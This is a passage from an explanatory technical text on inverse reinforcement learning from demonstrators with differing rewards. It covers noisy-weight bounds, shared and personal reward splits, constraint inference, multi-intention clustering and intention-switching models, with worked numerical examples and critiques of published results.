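The bracket is never positive, because πᵢ is the best policy under her own weights. So her loss is at most the last term, which is small when the noise is small. With slightly wrong weights, she chooses a different policy only when it is almost as good under w* as the best one.

Each feature's discounted total lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). If the noise on each weight has a typical size of σ, the average loss is therefore at most

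2dσ / (1 − γ)

Noothigattu and colleagues give the same bound for Gaussian noise, up to a constant, and add terms for noise with heavier tails. The average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, so the bound holds without those terms for any noise with a finite mean square.

With 5 features and γ = 0.9, the bound is 100σ. It guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if σ is at most 0.01, which is tiny compared with typical weights of up to 0.45. At σ = 0.5 the bound is 50, which is more than the largest possible loss.

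Losses can actually grow with the number of features. Suppose only one of 21 features matters under w* and the noise has σ = 0.05. One action offers 0.26 of the useful feature, and a million others offer every combination of the 20 useless ones. A typical demonstrator slightly likes about half of the useless features, and the action that combines exactly those is worth about 0.40 to her. About 85% of demonstrators choose such an action and earn nothing under w*. This example is adapted from Noothigattu and colleagues, whose version makes the useful action slightly too attractive for the argument to work with many features.

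The mixture did better on two ordinary grid tasks than the bound would suggest. In one, an agent fetches a bottle of milk, soothes crying babies on the way and tries not to disturb the others, with weights in w* of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The mixture's return was 3.93 at σ = 0.5 and 0.39 at σ = 1. In the other, a sailing task with ten random features, the return fell from 14.27 to 9.84. The returns stayed above zero even though the noise was as large as some of the weights.

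### When the best option isn't the most popular

Could a cleverer learner beat the mixture? Choosing the most popular behaviour is an obvious idea, but it can fail. Imagine three routes that differ in speed and scenery, with w* = (1, 1) and Gaussian noise of size 1 on both weights:

| Route | Speed | Scenery | Reward under w* | Share who take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
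| Fast | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 33% |
| Scenic | −0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 33% |

The balanced route is clearly the best under w*, but only a third of riders take it, because a rider does so only if both her weights are positive and neither is more than 1.9 times the other. If the weakness of the other two routes shrinks from −0.45 towards zero, the balanced route stays the best while its share of riders falls towards zero.

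A learner that knows the noise can still find the best route. If equal numbers of demonstrators take the fast and scenic routes, the two shared weights must be equal. The learner can then use the number who take the balanced route to work out how large those weights are relative to the noise.

Noothigattu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for problems with a single state. Let qₖ be the observed share of demonstrators who choose option k, and Q(w)ₖ the share predicted if the common weights are w. The algorithm minimises

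−Σ qₖ log Q(w)ₖ

The algorithm assumes Gaussian noise of a known size. The problem has no misleading local minima if, for each option, the differences between its features and those of the other options are linearly independent, which requires at least m − 1 features for m options. The test used 500 demonstrators and the three routes above, with all features doubled, which changes nobody's choice. When the specialised routes had only a small weakness, the most popular route was usually the wrong one. The algorithm almost always found the best route in 1,000 runs, except when that weakness was close to zero.

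They also claim that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the mixture, even with unlimited data. Their construction gives the three routes six features in three pairs, and each route is the balanced one for a different pair. The common weights are positive for one pair and zero for the other two, and the learner doesn't know which pair has the positive weights. If the demonstrators split three ways whichever pair it is, their choices contain no information about which route is best. Any algorithm must then give some route a probability of at most one third. If that route is the best one, the algorithm does no better than the mixture.

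The proof has a gap, however, because the model adds noise to every weight, including those that are zero, so riders would also respond to the four features that don't matter. With the numbers above and noise on all six weights, about 41% of riders take the best route and 30% take each of the others, so enough data would identify the best route.

More generally, a learner with unlimited data can always identify the best policy if every weight has Gaussian noise of known size. Let G(w*) be the average of the best returns that demonstrators can achieve, each measured under her own weights. G is convex, and its gradient is the demonstrators' average feature expectations. Gaussian noise makes G strictly convex in every direction that affects how policies rank, so two weight vectors that rank policies differently can't produce the same average feature expectations. The impossibility result still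 holds if the learner doesn't know which weights the noise affects, and nobody knows this for real people. In that case, matching the mixture is a sensible target.

### Opposed camps

The model of small differences does not fit A and B. The average of their rewards is C's reward, so the model treats C's reward as w* and theirs as w* plus noise of +1 or −1 on each side. Both demonstrators behave optimally under that average, so the mixture's loss is zero. The bound holds, but it measures loss under C's reward, and under their own rewards A and B each lose 2 units on every pass that takes the side they don't prefer.

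The assumption that everyone is really aiming for w* fails here. Noothigattu and colleagues defend it with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. People who speak a language share its grammar, but distraction and limited memory lead them to break the rules, and Rawls thought that people might follow shared moral rules imperfectly in the same way. This is plausible for slips and minor differences in taste, but it poorly describes two people who have each thought about the matter and want opposite things. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that a policy learned from people with wildly different rewards may not represent coherent behaviour.

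Camps also violate the recovery algorithm's assumptions. B likes passing on the right and dislikes passing on the left, so the noise on the two weights isn't independent. The noise also takes two values instead of following a bell curve. With equal numbers of passes on each side, the algorithm would estimate the same common reward for both sides.

### Learning the shared and personal parts separately

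Rather than average the differences away, a learner can estimate them. IRLEED did this for people with biases. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) does it for people who share a task but prefer different ways of doing it. Its method, multi-strategy reward distillation, gives strategy i the reward

rᵢ = r_task + αᵢ r_strategy,i

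where all strategies share r_task, and αᵢ sets how much the strategy's own reward counts. The fit includes a penalty on the square of each strategy reward, so anything that r_task can explain for everyone tends to end up there. The demonstrations need labels that say which strategy each one uses.

Later methods keep the same idea. *DROID* learns rewards and policies together from recordings alone, for uses such as surgery, where trial and error is unacceptable. In *Learning From Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer a reward with several components for each expert and penalise differences between experts' rewards. A second network estimates the preferences behind unlabelled trajectories.

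### Shared rules and personal preferences

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* draws the line elsewhere. Its method, MOCI, treats the shared part as a set C of forbidden states, and the personal part as reward weights. There are K types of demonstrator, and type k has weights wₖ and makes up a share pₖ of the data. The probability of a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ is

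P(ζ) = Σₖ pₖ exp(wₖ · f_ζ) / Z(C, wₖ) if ζ avoids every state in C, and 0 otherwise

where Z adds up exp(wₖ · f_ζ) over the permitted paths. The demonstrations have no labels, so the algorithm alternates between estimating each path's type and refitting the weights, a technique called expectation-maximisation. It then considers each state that nobody visited, forbids the one that raises the likelihood most, and repeats until the gain falls below a threshold.

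Forbidding an unvisited state can never lower the likelihood, since it only removes paths that nobody took. The threshold therefore largely determines which unvisited states the algorithm forbids. With one type of demonstrator, if the model assigns probability q to paths through an unvisited state, forbidding that state raises the average log-likelihood by −log(1 − q). At a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm forbids the state if q is more than about 5%. At a threshold of 2, q must be more than about 86%.

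This division suits A and B rather well. Nobody drives into the obstacle, so the middle is marked as forbidden, while A's and B's preferences for a side remain personal. But the search covers only unvisited states, so a single crash in the data would prevent the middle from being marked as forbidden.

The experiments used small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Ten trajectories came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. MOCI learned a positive weight on each expert's preferred terrain and marked the water as forbidden, along with some harmless squares that neither expert had visited. On a 5 by 5 grid, its mean squared error on the constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of expert. If each square is marked as either forbidden or allowed, 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong square of the 25, and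 0.25 to about six.

It would be natural to credit this to modelling the two experts separately. A further test in the paper's appendix suggests otherwise. It ran MOCI with one type and with two on the same mixed data, over 50 random datasets:

| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Forbidden squares found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Allowed squares wrongly forbidden | 2.2% | 2.1% |
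| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |

One type does almost as well as two, so most of the advantage over the earlier methods must come from something else. The paper describes the gain in likelihood as statistically significant, but it totals only about 0.7 over 20 trajectories. The second type adds five parameters to the model (four weights and a share), and the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, would require a gain of more than 5 to justify them. In this test, pooling the two experts did little harm to the inferred constraints, perhaps because both avoided the same water.

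Experts' shared constraints are hard to identify even when the experts' goals are known. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the learner the reward for each task and look for high-reward behaviour that the experts avoided. With only one task, the learner tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. More tasks help because they show more of the safe behaviour, as when a kitchen robot sees people both serve food and clear up. But their condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 500 for a 10 by 10 grid with five actions. Each expert must also be able to earn a higher reward by violating the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. They conclude that exact recovery is the wrong goal for realistic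 problems, and instead prove that their learner can do at least as well as the expert with almost no extra violation of the constraint.

### What decides which part is shared

In MOCI's grid, water has its own feature, so a very large negative weight on water for both experts would produce the same behaviour as a ban. The algorithm learned negative weights as well as the ban. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, notes more generally that two methods can produce the same policy while giving different meanings to rewards and unobserved constraints. The difference would matter if someone built a bridge, because a ban on the water squares might no longer apply, but people who hate water might still go round.

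A penalty on personal rewards determines how a model divides each person's reward into shared and personal parts. The two cyclists' weights for the street, the canal and the office are (0, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1). If the penalty is weak and treats everyone equally, the squared differences from the shared reward are smallest when that reward is (−1, 0, 1). The first cyclist then appears to have a personal liking for traffic, whereas most people would say that the shared task is to reach the office and that the second cyclist also dislikes traffic. Under this shared reward the canal has a value of 7.29 and the street 7.2, so a robot that pursued only the shared reward would avoid the street.

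*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that behaviour identifies a reward only up to potential shaping. Two people with identical goals could therefore end up with different fitted rewards. A penalty on differences between the fitted rewards helps because it favours the versions that agree most closely.

Better evidence can remove much of this ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider one person who does many tasks. Her reward in each task is θ + R, where θ is what she always cares about and R is a task reward the learner knows. A single task can't identify θ, but a learner that chooses the tasks can find it by binary search. In each state s, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. She stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive, so the learner adjusts R(s) until her choice changes. Each demonstration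 halves the uncertainty for every state at once. If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find it to within 0.01. A learner that can't choose the tasks makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) serious mistakes, where ε is the loss the person will tolerate.

The puddle at the obstacle is a simple version of the same test. A series of puddles of different sizes would measure how strongly A and B each prefer their side, but not how much of either preference to call shared. Even given the cyclists' exact weights, the learner could describe them as a street weight of 0 with one exception, or as −1 with two exceptions. If the aim is a small squared error, −1 is the better guess for a new rider drawn from the same mixture. A weight of 0 is better for a robot that should reach the office without adopting anyone's preferences about traffic.

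## Fitting several rewards instead of one

A mixture model doesn't need a shared reward, unlike methods that split each person's reward into shared and personal parts. In this model, each demonstration follows one of K separate rewards, called intentions. A and B can then each have their own reward, and neither reward has to be a distorted version of the other.

If each demonstration were labeled with its intention, a researcher could run ordinary IRL once per intention. Knowing who gave a demonstration isn't always enough to label it, because the same person can have different intentions at different times. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. Without labels, the learner has to work out both the rewards and which demonstrations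 belong to each.

### Sorting and refitting

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation (EM), the technique that MOCI uses to sort paths by type. The algorithm starts with random reward weights θⱼ and a random share ρⱼ for each intention j, then alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that demonstration i came from intention j:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ ∏ πⱼ(a | s) / Z

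Here πⱼ is the Boltzmann policy for θⱼ, the product is over all steps in the demonstration, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second step sets each share ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all demonstrations, then refits each θⱼ by ordinary IRL, with demonstration i weighted by zᵢⱼ.

Suppose demonstrators approach the obstacle with one of two equally common intentions. Those with the left intention go left with probability 0.8, and those with the right intention go right with probability 0.8. A demonstration of three passes that go left, left, right has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the left intention and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the right one, so it belongs to the left intention with probability 0.128/0.160 = 0.8. If all three passes go left, the probabilities under the two intentions are 0.512 and 0.008, and the demonstration belongs to the left intention with probability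 0.985.

Now suppose the data consist of these two demonstrations and their mirror images (right, right, left and three rights). In the refit, the left intention gets weights of 0.8, 0.985, 0.2 and 0.015 on the four demonstrations. The weighted share of left passes is

(0.8 × 2 + 0.985 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.015 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 0.792

so the probability of going left falls slightly, from 0.8 to 0.792. Further rounds bring it to about 0.789, where it stays.

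The result depends on the starting values, though. If both intentions start with a probability of 0.5, each demonstration is equally likely under either, so the refits are identical and the algorithm keeps C's reward for both. Random starting values avoid this case but can still lead to other bad results.

Any IRL method that fits one reward can do the refitting. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven of them on a 16 by 16 grid with a single expert. Their own method, which follows the gradient of the Boltzmann likelihood, performed best once it had 30 or more recordings. A's and B's recordings are easy to sort because their preferences are strong. At β = 2, each takes her preferred side 98.2% of the time, so three passes on the left are about 163,000 times as likely under A's reward as under B's. The mixture can recover both real reward gaps, whereas the pooled fit gives them a gap of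 zero.

### Why the learner needs repeated choices

Fitting a mixture can't recover the separate rewards if each demonstration contains only one pass, because two equal groups with opposite preferences would go left half the time overall, and so would a population that chooses by coin toss, like C.

Two passes per demonstration are enough to tell these populations apart if each camp follows its preference 80% of the time:

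| Population | Left both times | Once each way | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Everyone like C | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The first figure is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. People in the two camps repeat their choice 68% of the time, and coin-tossers 50%. With about 31 pairs, that difference equals two standard errors. The excess of 34% over 25% is the variance across people in the probability of going left, which is zero only if everyone has the same probability.

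Pairs of choices can therefore show that people differ, but not how. Suppose 18% of people always go left, 18% always go right and the other 64% toss a coin. Their rate of two lefts is 0.18 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 34%, the same as for the two camps. Three passes don't separate the populations either, since both produce three lefts 26% of the time. The rates of four lefts do differ, at 20.6% for the two camps and 22% for the population with coin-tossers. In general, it takes at least 2K − 1 choices per person to identify K kinds of chooser and their shares, so two kinds require three choices and three kinds require five.

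Longer tasks usually involve more choices, but not all of them help identify the intention behind a demonstration. If a driver's trips to two destinations share the first 90 steps, those steps have the same probabilities under both intentions. These probabilities cancel in the formula for zᵢⱼ, so only the steps after the routes diverge affect the assignment.

Repetition can also come from habit. If half of a group of people like C always go left and the other half always go right, a mixture model will infer two intentions with opposite rewards and wrongly predict what these people would do if a puddle appeared.

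### How many intentions?

EM needs the number of intentions in advance. The fit to the training data can't determine this number, because adding rewards never makes the best fit worse. With as many intentions as demonstrations, every demonstration can have its own reward, and the learner again has very little data for each.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, allows a separate reward for each demonstration but links them through a shared prior, which encodes how closely related the researcher expects the tasks to be. Demonstrations can thus inform each other without belonging to groups. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, do form groups, but let the data influence how many there are. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for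 a new group. The probability that demonstration m belongs to an existing group j is proportional to

nⱼ × P(demonstration m | rⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of other demonstrations in the group and rⱼ is the group's reward. For a new group, a constant α takes the place of nⱼ, and the reward comes from the prior.

Suppose eight demonstrations belong to the left intention and two to the right one, α is 1, and the next demonstration is three passes on the right. Each existing group's score is its size times the probability that its intention produces three rights, which gives 8 × 0.008 = 0.064 for the left group and 2 × 0.512 = 1.024 for the right. If all probabilities of going right are equally likely in advance for a new intention, it produces three rights a quarter of the time, so a new group scores α × 0.25 = 0.25. The demonstration therefore has a 77% chance of joining the right group, a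 19% chance of starting a new one, and a 5% chance of joining the left group. The algorithm repeatedly resamples these assignments and the rewards, so it returns a range of groupings.

Choi and Kim tested this in a driving simulator with three agents who had different rewards. They compared it with EM, which they allowed up to three or six intentions, and with a baseline that fitted each recording separately. The loss in this table is the average return that an agent would give up by following the learned reward instead of its own:

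| Method | Average loss | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Each recording separately | 0.52 | – |
| EM, up to 3 intentions | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM, up to 6 intentions | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when it was given the correct number of groups. It often merged two agents into one group, and with no spare groups it had little chance of separating them again. When given six, it usually ended up using about three. But even then its average loss was no better than the baseline's, so grouping only helps if the groups are right.

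With a Dirichlet process, one chooses α instead of K, which is less rigid but still an assumption. At α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior alone is about four for 36 demonstrations and between seven and eight for 1,000. The number of groups in the fitted model is therefore weak evidence about how many kinds of people there are.

### Better starting points

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that EM for IRL often stops at solutions that make the demonstrations quite probable but have poor rewards. To give EM a reasonable starting point, they calculate each recording's feature totals, group the recordings with any standard clustering algorithm, and set the initial shares and rewards from those groups.

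They prove that this works when the intentions are well separated. Let φ(τ) be the feature totals of a recording τ. For every typical recording τ of one intention, the condition is

φ(τ) · φ(τₐ) ≥ φ(τ) · φ(τ_b) + d

where τₐ is any typical recording of the same intention, τ_b is any recording of another intention, and d is a positive margin. Typical recordings of the same intention must also have similar feature totals, and less than half of an intention's recordings may be atypical. If the clustering algorithm puts a share of at most δ of the recordings in the wrong place, the starting point is within

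ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1) / (β′ + K − 1)

of a resting point of EM. The quantity β′ grows exponentially with the margin. With two intentions, no clustering errors and β′ = 99, ε is 0.02.

Snoswell and colleagues call such a start near-optimal, but ε measures only how much the assignments would change in the next round of EM. Two identical intentions at the obstacle also have an ε of zero, because their assignments wouldn't change either. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the rewards are close to the real ones.

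The separation condition also excludes some simple cases. Suppose A, B and C each make ten passes and the only feature is position. A's total is −10, B's is 10, and C's is 0 if her coin lands heads and tails equally often. Apart from the margin, both sides of the inequality are zero for C, so the condition fails. It always fails for someone whose feature totals lie midway between two other people's. But a clustering algorithm could easily separate totals near −10, 0 and 10, so the condition is much stricter than it needs to be. In experiments, Snoswell and colleagues found that the clustered start improved the learned rewards even in some cases where their assumptions might not hold. They also used it to find distinct driving styles in GPS recordings of taxis.

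Judging such experiments requires a way to score a set of learned rewards whose number and order may differ from the real ones. The score is the total loss when learned and real rewards are paired in the proportions that minimise it. Suppose half the population is like A and half like B, but the learner gives the left reward a share of 75%. Then a quarter of the population must be people like B paired with the left reward. Each loses 2 units, so the score is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

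### Adversarial methods with a code for each intention

With adversarial training, a single policy can represent all the intentions in a mixture. InfoGAIL, an extension of GAIL, gives the policy a code at the start of each attempt and rewards behaviour that would let an observer guess the code. With two codes, a policy that always passes the obstacle on the left gets no extra reward, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the code. Going left for the first code and right for the second makes the codes easy to recognise and matches the demonstrations.

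This discourages the policy from copying one demonstrator and ignoring the other, but it doesn't guarantee that the codes match people's goals. A policy could go left quickly for one code and left slowly for the other. The number of codes is also fixed in advance. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) note in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the grouping gets worse if the policy fails to learn one of the behaviours. A later version, Ess-InfoGAIL, uses a small number of demonstrations labelled by intention to guide the codes.

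### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

Mone and colleagues propose grouping the recordings first, without reference to rewards. Their method, CoMI-IRL, has three stages:

1. A neural network called a transformer converts each recording into a list of numbers, or embedding. Training passes each recording through the network twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and pulls the two results together while pushing other recordings away. It also pulls short segments towards the recording they came from.
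2. The method links each recording to those with the most similar embeddings. If the resulting network of links falls into separate pieces, each piece is a group. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for densely connected communities and keeps a grouping that changes little when its settings change.
3. An ordinary method such as AIRL or GAIL learns a reward from each group separately.

They tested it on five simulated robots. Reacher and Pusher, two robot arms, each had six possible goals. The other three could walk, hop or run forward, do so backward, or stay balanced. The researchers trained one policy for each goal and recorded 100 demonstrations from each. CoMI-IRL received no labels and no number of groups. Ess-InfoGAIL received labelled examples amounting to 1% of the data and a fixed number of codes. The table shows how well the groups matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and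 0 means no relationship:

| Robot | Real number | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct number of codes on all five robots, and CoMI-IRL equalled or beat it on each one. CoMI-IRL's policies also earned significantly more reward on all five. These conflicts are demanding because a robot can't run forward and backward at once, but they are also unusually easy to see in the recordings.

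In some environments, the demonstrations are easy to group even with a simpler method. When Mone and colleagues applied their graph-based grouping to the original recordings, without the transformer, it matched the real groups perfectly on Pusher and Hopper and scored 0.90 on HalfCheetah. The transformer made the largest difference on Reacher and Walker, where grouping without it scored 0.01 and 0.50, respectively.

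But better groups didn't clearly lead to better rewards. The researchers also measured the distance between the learned and real rewards on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and unrelated rewards score about 0.71. On Walker, the distance was 0.58 for CoMI-IRL and 0.59 for the simple version. The difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant on any of the four robots other than Reacher. On Hopper, the best distance was 0.56 even though the groups were perfect. Most of the error there must come from learning a reward from a single group, which sorting can't fix.

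Mone and colleagues also tried a Dirichlet-process method on these robots, and it failed almost completely to recover the real groups, scoring 0.07 on Walker and zero on the others. But they had to use a version without planning, because the full calculation would have taken about 50 hours per round of sampling. The result shows how much computation these methods need in continuous environments, but it is weak evidence of how well the full version would work.

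### When similar behaviour is a poor guide to reward

Grouping by behaviour assumes that people who behave alike have similar rewards and people who behave differently don't. The second part of this assumption fails in Reacher, where a robot arm can reach each goal with its elbow bent either way. The real reward depends only on how close the fingertip gets to the goal, so it is the same for both elbow positions, but CoMI-IRL separated them and found 12 groups instead of six. Mone and colleagues present the extra groups as a discovery, and they are useful for some purposes, such as letting a user choose how the robot bends its elbow.

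Splitting demonstrations of the same goal by how the elbow bends damaged the learned rewards. A reward learned from one group penalises the other way of bending the elbow, so its average distance from the real reward was 0.71, no better than an unrelated reward. Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes did better, at 0.62. When Mone and colleagues combined the two rewards for each goal by taking the larger value at each point, the distance fell to 0.54. They could do this because they knew which groups had the same goal, which someone with recordings of strangers would have to find out another way.

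Grouping by behaviour can also make the opposite mistake of putting together people who act alike for different reasons. The cyclist who avoids traffic and the one who misread the map make identical trips, so they end up in the same group, but a mixture of rewards could not separate them either. The two approaches can differ when trips share most of a route, because the recordings may look very similar overall while EM responds only to the steps that differ. A reward-based method can therefore detect a small difference in behaviour that reflects a large difference in goals, provided it already has roughly the right rewards.

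New data can also change the groups. Mone and colleagues removed some behaviours, trained CoMI-IRL on the rest, then added the missing ones. CoMI-IRL found the right number of groups in the Reacher and Pusher data, but too many in Hopper and HalfCheetah. A researcher who treats each group as a separate kind of person would then count too many kinds.

### When the intention changes partway through

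Assuming a single intention per demonstration makes little sense for long recordings, such as those of a mouse that spends seven hours in a labyrinth. Michini and How allow the intention to change within a recording by grouping individual observations instead of whole recordings, so that a simple reward can explain each group. Zhu and colleagues describe a family of methods that search for the most likely way to cut each recording into segments, each with its own "locally consistent" reward. The consistency assumption then applies only within a segment. One such method, by Nguyen and colleagues (2015), extends the EM algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues to segments, but it works only in environments with a convenient mathematical form.

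If a model can assign each step to any intention without regard to the surrounding steps, it will treat every mistake by the demonstrator as a change of intention. Zhu and colleagues say that this is why Dirichlet-process methods tend to create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), uses a Markov chain, in which the next intention depends only on the current one. HIQL learns the transition probabilities along with the rewards, and it uses both earlier and later steps to judge which intention was active at any moment.

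Suppose an intention persists from one pass to the next with probability 0.95, and each intention takes its preferred side with probability 0.8. Someone goes left many times, then right n times, then left many times again. Either she slipped n times, or she switched to the right intention and back. Each right pass is four times as likely under the right intention, but the two switches divide the odds by (0.95/0.05)² = 361. The odds of a change of mind are therefore

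4ⁿ / 361

This is about 0.01 for a single right pass, 0.7 for four and 2.8 for five. The model treats short runs as slips and longer ones as changes of intention.

Zhu and colleagues compared HIQL with dynamic IRL, in which the reward drifts smoothly between several maps of goals. HIQL predicted behaviour better in their simulated grid and in the mouse labyrinth. They conclude that step changes describe animals' intentions better than smooth ones. But in the simulated grid, HIQL was already better when both methods had only one intention, so part of its advantage has another cause. The two methods also learn rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how intentions change.

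Zhu and colleagues chose the number of intentions for the water-deprived mice with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. It favoured two intentions, which they call "thirsty", where the mouse goes directly to the water, and "tired", where it returns to the entrance and stays there. In a different task, nine mice chose between two spouts, and the side with water changed from time to time. Two and three intentions were both reasonable by the same criterion, and the researchers chose three because it made more biological sense.

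### Switching that depends on history

A Markov chain has no memory of how long an intention has lasted or what has happened since it began. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* replaces the chain with a recurrent neural network, which reads a recording step by step and keeps a summary of what it has read. At each step i, the network gives every intention k a weight f(φᵢ)ₖ, where φᵢ is the information it receives. The method, PRISM, then combines this weight with the probability of the observed action:

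P(zᵢ = k) = f(φᵢ)ₖ πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σⱼ f(φᵢ)ⱼ πⱼ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where zᵢ is the intention at step i. Suppose the network gives the left intention a weight of 0.9, but the next pass is on the right. The two terms are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the left intention still has a probability of 69%. As in the original EM algorithm, PRISM uses these probabilities as weights when it refits the rewards, and it also uses them to train the network.

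The first test used a version of Zhu and colleagues' 5 by 5 grid, in which an agent heads for a goal or gives up and returns to the start. The chance of switching between these intentions at each barrier is min(0.15c, 0.9) instead of a fixed 30%. Here c is a hidden count of the barriers the agent has hit since its last switch, so the chance is 15% at the first barrier, 30% at the second and 45% at the third. No Markov chain over two intentions can represent this exactly, because the current intention doesn't determine the count.

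PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best. This table shows how far the value of each state under the recovered policy was from the true one, on average (lower is better):

| Method | Goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL, two intentions | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| The same reward solver with one intention | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

According to the paper's text, PRISM has the lowest error under both intentions, but the single reward had a lower error for the goal. We would expect this if the pooled fit mostly reflected the more common behaviour and matched the other less well. PRISM's error is only 0.11 lower than HIQL's for the goal, which is well within the variation between runs. For giving up, it is 0.52 lower, a little more than either method's spread, and the paper attributes this gap to HIQL's inability to keep count of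 the barriers.

On held-out data from the labyrinth, PRISM with three intentions achieved a log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method that also takes history into account. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, against 48% for SWIRL. SWIRL represents history by treating the last few locations as a single state, which gives 127² = 16,129 combinations for just two locations. PRISM's network avoids this growth and can learn how much history to use.

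PRISM also divided recordings of people remotely steering a robot arm into four phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings. Neither the people nor the robot had conflicting goals in the way A and B do. Someone who grasps a cup and then carries it may be pursuing one plan, with a different immediate task at each stage.

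### Whether the intentions are real

A better prediction score is weak evidence that the intentions exist. PRISM's score in the labyrinth keeps rising with more intentions, from −0.87 with one to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. The gains get smaller from four onwards, but they don't stop, although the paper describes a plateau. With the robot arm, the score rises from −2.52 to −0.82 over the same range, and the researchers settled on four because the segments became too short to interpret with more. So the score alone doesn't justify choosing three intentions for the mice or four for the robot arm.

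Another possible problem with the labyrinth result is that the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse is about to take. If a similar network received C's next choice of side before selecting an intention, it could assign every left pass to an intention that always goes left and every right pass to one that always goes right. The model would then predict every toss of her coin perfectly, when the best possible score without this information is log 0.5 = −0.69. The paper doesn't state whether it hides the current action when it scores held-out data. If it doesn't, access to that action could account for some of PRISM's lead over SWIRL.

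Smooth, orderly segments also prove little by themselves. In the labyrinth, PRISM penalises rapid changes of intention, so the fitting favours long segments. The segment boundaries line up with recorded visits to the water port and the entrance, which is better evidence, and SWIRL found similar intentions in the same mice.

Even so, a single goal could explain much of this switching. Because of the 90-second wait between drinks, a mouse that wanted only water had no immediate reason to stay at the port after drinking. The model needs a second intention to explain the switch because its state contains only the mouse's location. If the state also included the time since the last drink, one reward could produce both behaviours. This is the missing-information problem described earlier, and the solution may be to add information to the state instead of adding rewards.

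The strongest evidence for a real thirst intention comes from the mice that had plenty of water. When Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to recordings of these mice, it again returned two intentions, but not the one they had attributed to thirst, which led to the water port. One of the two kept the mouse wandering through the labyrinth, and the other took it back to the entrance. The researchers chose the names "exploring" and "tired" themselves, but they didn't choose which mice would head for the water.

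## Choosing what to do when demonstrators want different things

Suppose a mixture model has recovered A's reward and B's reward exactly. When a delivery robot reaches the obstacle, it still has to go one way or the other. More demonstrations wouldn't determine which way, because they would only show what each person wants, and the model has already recovered that. The robot's designer needs a rule for combining the two rewards or choosing between them.

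To make a compromise possible, give the robot a third option, a detour that both people like fairly well. Adding 1 to A's and B's rewards and then halving them doesn't change what either would do, and it turns their rewards for the two sides into 1 and 0:

| | Left | Right | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Hitting the obstacle is worth −4.5 to both of them on this scale, so we can leave it out for now.

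### Ways to decide

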